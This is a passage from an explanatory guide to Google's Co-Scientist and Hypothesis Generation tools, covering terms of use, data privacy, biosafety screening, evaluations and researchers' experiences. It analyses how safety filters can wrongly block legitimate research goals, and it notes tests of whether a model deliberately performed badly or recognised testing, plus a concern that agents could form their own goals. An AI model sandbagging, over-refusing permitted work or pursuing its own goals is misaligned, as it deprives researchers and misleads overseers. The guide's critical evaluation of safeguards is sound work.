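Organisations that use Co-Scientist through Google Cloud have a contract with similar limits but firmer wording. Output "may not be used" until the customer has reviewed, verified and adapted it. The current version drops several restrictions that were still in force in April 2026.

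| | Terms of 22 April 2026 | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Only with Google's written permission | Allowed |
| Showing output to a third party | Only with Google's written permission | Allowed |
| Publishing results | Needed Google's written agreement and a citation of the preprint | No specific clause |
| Using Google's name to endorse the work | Only with Google's written permission | No specific clause |
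| Laws on human subjects, animal welfare and biosafety | Explicit ban on breaking them | No specific clause |
| Plagiarism and academic dishonesty | Banned | Banned |
| Clinical use and human subject research | Excluded | Excluded |

Google Cloud allows commercial use and sharing when customers use Co-Scientist with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, its service for building AI agents. The same permission may not apply to customers who access Co-Scientist another way.

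Although Google dropped the clause on research laws, customers must still obey the law and follow Google's Acceptable Use Policy and Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which apply to its AI products generally. Google may have considered the clause redundant, but it was the only part of the Co-Scientist terms that mentioned biosafety, and it would have been a useful reminder in a contract for a tool that designs experiments.

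### What happens to research goals and results

Google does not seem to have published a privacy notice for either tool. The policy and the help page don't cover whether Google trains models on research goals, how long it keeps the goals or whether its staff can read them.

Google has not published data rules for the science tools, so the closest guide is its *Privacy Notice* for another Google Labs product. For that product, Google collects users' inputs and the tool's outputs and uses both to improve its products and machine-learning technology. Human reviewers read and annotate some of this material, and Google stores a user's history for up to 18 months by default. The rules for the science tools may be stricter, but for now researchers should assume that somebody at the company could read a research goal.

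This is probably a small risk for the yeast group. A company with an undisclosed drug target has more to lose and would do better to negotiate terms through Google Cloud. An academic group could give only the general class of a new compound, although a vaguer goal will probably produce a weaker report.

Safety monitoring is another reason to expect Google to keep records. In the research version of Co-Scientist, the developers logged and stored all system activity for analysis and auditing. Such logs would help Google investigate a dangerous request, but they would also contain the unpublished ideas of honest users.

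NotebookLM is a different product, so a user who adds papers to a goal report there should check its privacy terms. The user should also make sure the publisher's licence allows the upload.

Google's *Help with Hypothesis Generation* lists an article on downloading the tool's data, but none on deleting it. Downloading data from a Google account does not remove it from the company's servers, according to Google's general account help. Before entering a research goal that they may later need to erase, perhaps under an agreement with a commercial partner, researchers should ask Google how to delete it.

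The Intended Use Policy does not cover ownership of the output. Google wrote in its general terms of service, updated in May 2024, that it would not claim ownership of original content its services generate. That probably applies to these tools too, but it doesn't give a user exclusive rights to an idea, and another group with a similar goal might receive a similar hypothesis. The Co-Scientist terms for Google Cloud customers don't cover ownership either, so it depends on their wider agreement with Google.

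Patents are more complicated because US courts have held that an inventor must be human. A group that hopes to patent a result should record what its members contributed, including how they changed the system's proposal.

### Why a hypothesis generator could be misused

Much research is dual-use, meaning people could use the same knowledge to help or to harm. For instance, scientists study how infections spread to stop them, but someone else might want to use that knowledge to make a weapon. Gottweis and colleagues list dangerous research goals among the risks of Co-Scientist, along with safe goals that lead to unsafe hypotheses.

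A search engine can also return dangerous information, but a hypothesis generator can connect findings from different fields, look for weaknesses in a plan and suggest experiments. The same abilities make it useful to honest scientists, so Google can't remove the danger simply by making the system worse at biology.

The danger also has limits. A hypothesis can fail when tested, and the leukaemia tests showed that this can happen in a dish of cells even with an approved drug and a plausible rationale. Someone with harmful intentions would also still need materials, equipment and practical skill, although a system that helps a novice avoid mistakes could reduce the skill required. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

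Gottweis and colleagues treat ethical risks separately. An experiment could violate the norms of its field, for example by causing needless suffering to animals, even if it had no use as a weapon. They also raise a longer-term concern that AI agents could develop their own goals and influence the direction of research. They offer no evidence that Co-Scientist has done this.

### How the system screens goals and hypotheses

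The first safeguard is the training and filtering built into Gemini. Co-Scientist adds its own checks at several points in a run. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced additional safeguards using classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe".

| Safeguard | What it does | Result given in the preprint or launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of research goals | Rejects a goal that appears unsafe | Passed all checks on 1,200 test goals |
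| Safety review of each hypothesis | Keeps unsafe hypotheses out of the tournament and hides them from the user | None |
| Monitoring of research directions | Alerts the user if the work appears to be heading somewhere unsafe | None |
| Custom classifiers | Flag unethical goals and limit the release of unsafe information | None |

The second check matters because a harmless research question can lead to dangerous hypotheses. For example, a microbiologist who asks how resistance genes move between bacteria may want to stop them, but some hypotheses could suggest ways to spread resistance. The system reviews each hypothesis, so it can remove the dangerous ones and continue with the rest.

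The Reflection agent's first safety check, made without a literature search, should catch obvious problems but may be less reliable for specialised ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that language models may disagree with human experts in specialised fields. They recommend involving experts and suggest that uncertain outputs may need manual review. Google has not said whether people review borderline cases in Hypothesis Generation.

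The alerts about research directions mainly help honest scientists, who may not have noticed where a project was heading. Google selects applicants for Hypothesis Generation, which gives it some control over who uses the system.

These descriptions all concern Co-Scientist. Google has not described equivalent safeguards for Literature Insights, which could also gather sensitive findings from separate papers. Gemini's general safeguards presumably apply to Literature Insights, but it is unclear whether the custom classifiers do.

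### The test with 1,200 research goals

For the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues used language models to help compile 1,200 adversarial research goals of varying complexity across 40 biomedical and scientific topics. Co-Scientist was supposed to reject these goals, and it passed every check. The researchers called the analysis preliminary. They kept the goals private because of their sensitive content but offered to share them on request.

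This is a good result for a first test, but the 1,200 goals were not a random sample of dangerous requests and may not resemble what real users would ask. If they had been a random sample, a perfect score would suggest that the system misses no more than about one in 400 dangerous requests. For a single topic, with an average of 30 goals, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%.

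The published account also does not report results for legitimate research goals in the same subjects. A filter that rejected every question about infectious disease would pass an adversarial test on that subject, but it would be useless to vaccine researchers.

Even a low rate of false alarms could affect many scientists. Suppose users submitted 100,000 research goals, of which 10 were dangerous, and a filter caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would block about 1,000 legitimate goals, or 100 for every dangerous one. Google could block fewer legitimate goals by making the filter less strict, at the risk of missing a dangerous one, or by having experts review the flagged goals.

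Google's help page for Hypothesis Generation does not describe a way to appeal when the system rejects a researcher's goal. Researchers can send feedback about the tool, which may be their best option for now.

The test was also limited to research goals. Gottweis and colleagues write that developers must test every component of such a system separately, including its handling of intermediate and final hypotheses. They don't report how often the hypothesis review catches unsafe ideas that arise from acceptable goals, though catching these may be the harder problem.

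### What Google has published since

Most of the 2026 *Nature* paper's safety details are in a supplementary note. In its launch post, Google DeepMind reports "extensive internal and external safety evaluations" of Co-Scientist. Because the system had shown skill in the life and physical sciences, the company also conducted what it calls independent evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It used the findings to develop the custom classifiers.

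Those evaluations sound better suited to the most serious risks than the preliminary test was. But the post does not name the evaluators, give the number of tests or report how often the system produced something dangerous. Building classifiers in response was sensible, but without before-and-after results, readers can't tell how much the classifiers helped.

Google publishes more about its general models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One set covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

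Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, as Digital Journal reported on 30 September in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about ten pages to these four kinds of weapons. The assessment includes tests against the Critical Capability Levels and tests by outside organisations. Google also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately performed badly, since either could make a dangerous model look safe.

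Google doesn't name the model behind Hypothesis Generation, so its findings on Argon's biological risks can't establish how safe the tool is. The findings may not describe Google's most capable model either, because Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced another model as the company's strongest in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October.

A system of agents can also behave differently from the model it uses. Co-Scientist can search, criticise and revise for hours, so it might get further with a dangerous problem than the same model answering once. But its extra checks might stop a request that the model alone would answer. Only tests of the complete product would show which effect is larger.

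### What outsiders cannot check

Google has not released Co-Scientist's code. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, a catalogue entry on the system, notes that the supplementary material contains pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) and the agents' prompts. Outsiders can use these to study how the agents are supposed to work, but not to measure how well the safeguards in Google's product perform.

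There is a reasonable safety argument for keeping the system on Google's own servers, where the company can screen requests, update the classifiers and withdraw access. Publishing the complete test questions could also give people dangerous ideas. But these restrictions mean that scientists, regulators and biosafety specialists have to trust Google's account of the results.

Google could publish much more without releasing the code or the test questions. For each broad subject, it could report how many dangerous goals it tested, how many of those the system rejected, and how many legitimate goals the system rejected by mistake. It could give similar figures for hypotheses, name the outside evaluators and state which version of the product they tested. None of this would tell anyone how to make a weapon, and a university biosafety committee could use it to decide how closely to supervise the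 tool's use.

Until then, a laboratory should not treat the system's acceptance of a research goal as a safety approval. The laboratory's members know which organisms they have, what their building can safely contain and who will do the work, but the system may not have this information. An experiment with a pathogen that the system proposes still needs the same institutional review as one that a colleague suggested.

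## What researchers report, and which work still falls to them

Most of the scientists who have described using Co-Scientist in detail worked with Google while it was developing the system. In its launch post, Google DeepMind thanks ten collaborators by name. In June 2026, Google promoted four of these collaborations in Meares's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (2026), and Google DeepMind's website has longer accounts of individual projects.

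| Researchers | Connection with Google | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Clare Bryant, University of Cambridge | Collaborator thanked in the launch post | Two to three years of work may take six months |
| Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg, biologists who study ageing | Collaborators thanked in the launch post | Up to six months of analysis took a few days |
| Ritu Raman, MIT, and Ryan Flynn, Boston Children's Hospital | Collaborators thanked in the launch post | Raman quickly got to grips with a literature that would usually take months |
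| Filippo Menolascina, University of Edinburgh | Early tester thanked in the launch post | Months of work took a few hours |
| Gary Peltz, Stanford | Co-author of the *Nature* paper | The system suggested drugs he had not chosen himself |
| José Penadés, Imperial College London | Co-author of the *Nature* paper | The system reached his group's unpublished hypothesis |
| Diana Ferro, Bambino Gesù children's hospital | Not among the people thanked; connection unclear | AI speeds up discovery, but scientists must train their critical thinking |

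According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Google approached Penadés's team, which decided to set the system a question the team had already explored.

All these accounts are about Co-Scientist, and most of the work they describe began before Google released Hypothesis Generation. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of Literature Insights.

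### What the collaborators did with it

Bryant studies why some infections cause severe disease when they jump from animals to people. According to Google DeepMind's *Finding the molecular switches behind new infectious diseases* (2026), she began by giving Co-Scientist a summary of a grant proposal on flu in birds and humans. She had already considered some of the hypotheses it returned, and found the unfamiliar ones more useful.

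After winning the grant, she entered the full proposal, and the system prioritized a protein she had not been considering. She then added unpublished results. Over several exchanges, the suggestions narrowed from whole proteins to particular amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Her team is now building cell lines with mutations at those positions.

The six-month figure is a forecast, and Bryant says it depends on whether the system picked the right targets. Other researchers may also find her way of working hard to copy, because she gave Co-Scientist unpublished material. Google DeepMind says that material stayed confidential within Co-Scientist, but Google has published no similar assurance for Hypothesis Generation.

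Abudayyeh and Gootenberg switch thousands of genes on or off to find changes that make aged cells behave like younger ones. Co-Scientist proposed more than 20 genetic factors to try, and laboratory tests confirmed "a couple", according to Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging*. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many factors the laboratory tested, so the success rate could be about 10% or less if it tested all of them, or much higher if it tested only three or four.

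The pair also use the system to interpret their experimental results by comparing them with earlier papers. They report that this cuts up to six months of work to a few days. This could be the more useful application for a laboratory that already has plenty of data and ideas, although someone still has to check the interpretation.

Raman, a mechanical engineer who builds living nerve and muscle tissue, used Co-Scientist to start researching ALS, a field new to her. The best leads involved cell-surface molecules, which she lacked the expertise to study, so she began working with her husband, Flynn, a chemical biologist who studies them. In Google DeepMind's *Uniting biological toolkits for a new approach to ALS*, they describe combining pieces of the top-ranked ideas into something new. They had to recognise which pieces were worth keeping and which experiments needed another specialist.

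The two Italian newspaper interviews, both in Il Sole 24 Ore, are with Menolascina (*«Risolto in poche ore il lavoro di mesi»*, 2026) and Ferro (*Lo scienziato accelera le scoperte con l’AI*, 2026). Menolascina had been testing the system for months by July. Ferro may be the most independent of these users, since Google DeepMind does not list her as a collaborator, but she could have got access through one of its partner institutions.

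The time savings are all estimates, because none of these researchers had a second team do the same work without Co-Scientist. People can easily overestimate how long a job would have taken. The savings could still be large, because reading thousands of papers is slow and the system does it quickly.

### Peltz's advice to other users

Peltz told Dolan (2025), in an interview for *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that his group used a single prompt for the published liver fibrosis work. They prepared it carefully, naming both the area (epigenetic effects) and the method (their liver organoids). He says it is usually better to define the question by going back and forth with an AI system.

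He also checked how new the vorinostat suggestion was. PubMed listed more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, but only seven mentioned the drug. Four were not about fibrosis and another only listed the drug in a data table, which left two that had tested it. This supports his view that the drug was neglected, but it doesn't rebut the critics' claim that its whole class was well known, because a search for vorinostat would miss papers on related drugs.

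Peltz thinks AI output is most valuable to experts in the subject, because they are best able to assess and use it. Raman's experience suggests that newcomers can benefit too. But newcomers save time by not reading the literature, so they are less likely to notice when the system has misread it.

### Critics and missing users

In 2025, Sarah Beery, a computer vision researcher at MIT, doubted that scientists would seriously use Co-Scientist. She told TechCrunch she wasn't sure the scientific community wanted a system for generating hypotheses. She was commenting on the announcement, not on her own use of the system.

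The collaborators' enthusiasm is some evidence against her view, but Google DeepMind has since conceded part of her point. In its May launch post, it called the search for ideas "a significant bottleneck for progress", but in its July essay on AI agents, it wrote that most scientists "have no shortage of ideas" and that the challenge is knowing which to pursue. The July account fits the other evidence better.

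Detailed accounts from disappointed users are hard to find. Their absence is weak evidence that users are satisfied, because Google chooses who gets access and which projects to publicise. A scientist who gets a dull report has little reason to write about it, and one who spent six months on a bad hypothesis would only be discovering that it was bad around now.

### Four hours of expert time

For the leukaemia study, which led to laboratory tests, Gottweis and colleagues report that experts spent less than an hour setting the research goal and about three hours choosing candidates from the results.

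However, those hours came from specialists and don't include the experiments. A less experienced user, or anyone who checks the papers behind each idea, would probably need longer.

Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's lead developers, warns in the July essay that one hallucinated claim deep in a report can invalidate the whole report. He wants models to indicate when their answers are uncertain. He cites AlphaFold, which gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein shape, so researchers know when to use another method. Google DeepMind says that doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem. An Elo rating can't provide this measure of confidence because it only compares ideas within a run.

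### What scientists told Google and MIT

The September 2026 study by Codreanu and colleagues is the broadest evidence on whether AI's help leads to discoveries. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, produced it together. The study's three leaders work at Google or Google DeepMind, and 15 of its 18 authors have a position at one of those two.

They used three sources of data:

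- **Gemini use.** They took about 15 million anonymised interactions and used software to remove non-work and educational ones, select occupations in which research is common, and then pick out scientific work.
- **Specialised models.** They collected publication and citation data on 2,690 AI models built for particular scientific tasks, such as predicting protein shapes or the weather.
- **A survey.** They questioned 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

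The 15 million interactions show what scientists ask Gemini to do, but not whether the answers led to a discovery. The figures on time and backlogs come from the much smaller survey. Its respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research.

Codreanu and Gamble (2026) discuss the survey results in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Of the scientists surveyed, 41%, or about 260 people, reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

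Among scientists who saved time with AI, 88% spent more than a tenth of the time saved verifying the output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

None of these self-reports is specific to Hypothesis Generation or Literature Insights. Google also has a commercial interest in the results, although the backlog and the effort of checking don't make its products look good. A backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget.

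### Do more hypotheses mean more discoveries?

A rough formula shows why a longer list may not help:

Expected discoveries = hypotheses tested × share that prove correct

Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a year and 10% of those it chooses are correct. The table uses invented numbers to compare four situations.

| Situation | Hypotheses available | Tested | Share correct among those tested | Expected discoveries |
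|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 30 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A longer list | 300 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A longer list and better choices | 300 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Same list, more time for experiments | 30 | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |

Better choices help most in this example, so the ranking matters more than the length of the list. Seven extra hours a week could also help, but only if people's time limits the experiments. If the wine-yeast group is waiting for a free fermenter, the extra hours won't speed up its experiments.

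Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses in the backlog are worth considering, though he did not measure their quality. He is optimistic that AI can help choose among them by scoring feasibility, novelty and expected value, but deciding how much each criterion should count is difficult.

Suppose the yeast group thinks its transport hypothesis has a 40% chance of being right and its membrane hypothesis a 10% chance, and each would take two months to test. The membrane hypothesis is the better choice only if confirming it would be worth more than four times as much as confirming the transport hypothesis. A model can help estimate the chances, but the group has to decide how much each result would be worth.

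Fields that can test ideas on a computer should benefit sooner. Codreanu notes that these fields can complete the whole cycle without a laboratory, although computing power and good data still limit them. In most other fields, Google DeepMind expects the gap between ideas and tests to widen. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

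Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. It also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test the resulting hypotheses. Publishing every result would provide the full count of successes and failures that is still missing.

### Why scientists are still needed

In May 2026, *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin along with an editorial that Nature Asia lists as *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*.

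The collaborators' accounts suggest that good science with Co-Scientist has so far needed people at several points. Penadés's group had identified the puzzle, Peltz chose the experimental method, and Bryant decided which unpublished results to add. All of them relied on people to run the experiments. A later system might still take over more of the work.

In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science argues more generally that AI models can learn only from human scientists, and that their lack of common sense can lead them to recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. The tests in which AI judges struggled with feasibility showed a similar weakness. Models may depend less on human scientists if automated laboratories let them collect their own measurements.

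Mathematics is already different because a computer can check a formal proof. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at the company, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Biologists are further from this because hypotheses about cells still have to be tested on cells.

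Researchers need expert judgement to use AI agents well, but Google DeepMind warns that the agents could leave young scientists without the necessary skills. It suggests that graduate students spend some periods working without the agents. A student who has never searched the literature unaided may not recognise a bad search.

### Do the tools narrow research?

Some researchers worry that models trained on existing papers will steer scientists towards familiar, incremental questions. The survey gives this worry some support, since about half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

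But most respondents said AI gave them more access to ideas from other disciplines, and reported greater ambition and broader research agendas. Codreanu thinks both effects can happen at once. AI can show a scientist a useful method from another field, but when the scientist picks a project, the easy and obvious ones are now even easier.

The questions also differed, since respondents reported broader agendas when asked about their fields and safer projects when asked about themselves. People generally know their own projects better than their field's, so their reports of safer projects may be more reliable.

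The collaborators' experience suggests the opposite. Raman moved into a disease she had never studied, and Bryant found a protein she would have missed. These are real examples of broader research, but Google selected them, and a field can narrow even as individual scientists in it broaden their work. If 50 laboratories studying 50 different proteins all asked the same system for advice, each might get a suggestion that was new to it, but several might end up working on the same protein.

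Google DeepMind says that agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe, known ideas, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to be wrong. Checking every claim against published papers makes hypotheses more reliable, but may also count against ideas with little literature behind them. The Evolution agent should help by deliberately departing from existing ideas, though the hypotheses it produces still have to win in the tournament.

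Publication records would be better evidence than a survey, because they show what a whole field is working on. But papers appear long after scientists choose their projects, so the records can't yet show much about tools Google released in May 2026. In the meantime, a laboratory can watch for the effect in its own work. The yeast group could write down its best three explanations before opening a goal report, then reread the list when choosing an experiment. If it has dropped a risky idea, it should be able to point to the evidence that changed its mind.
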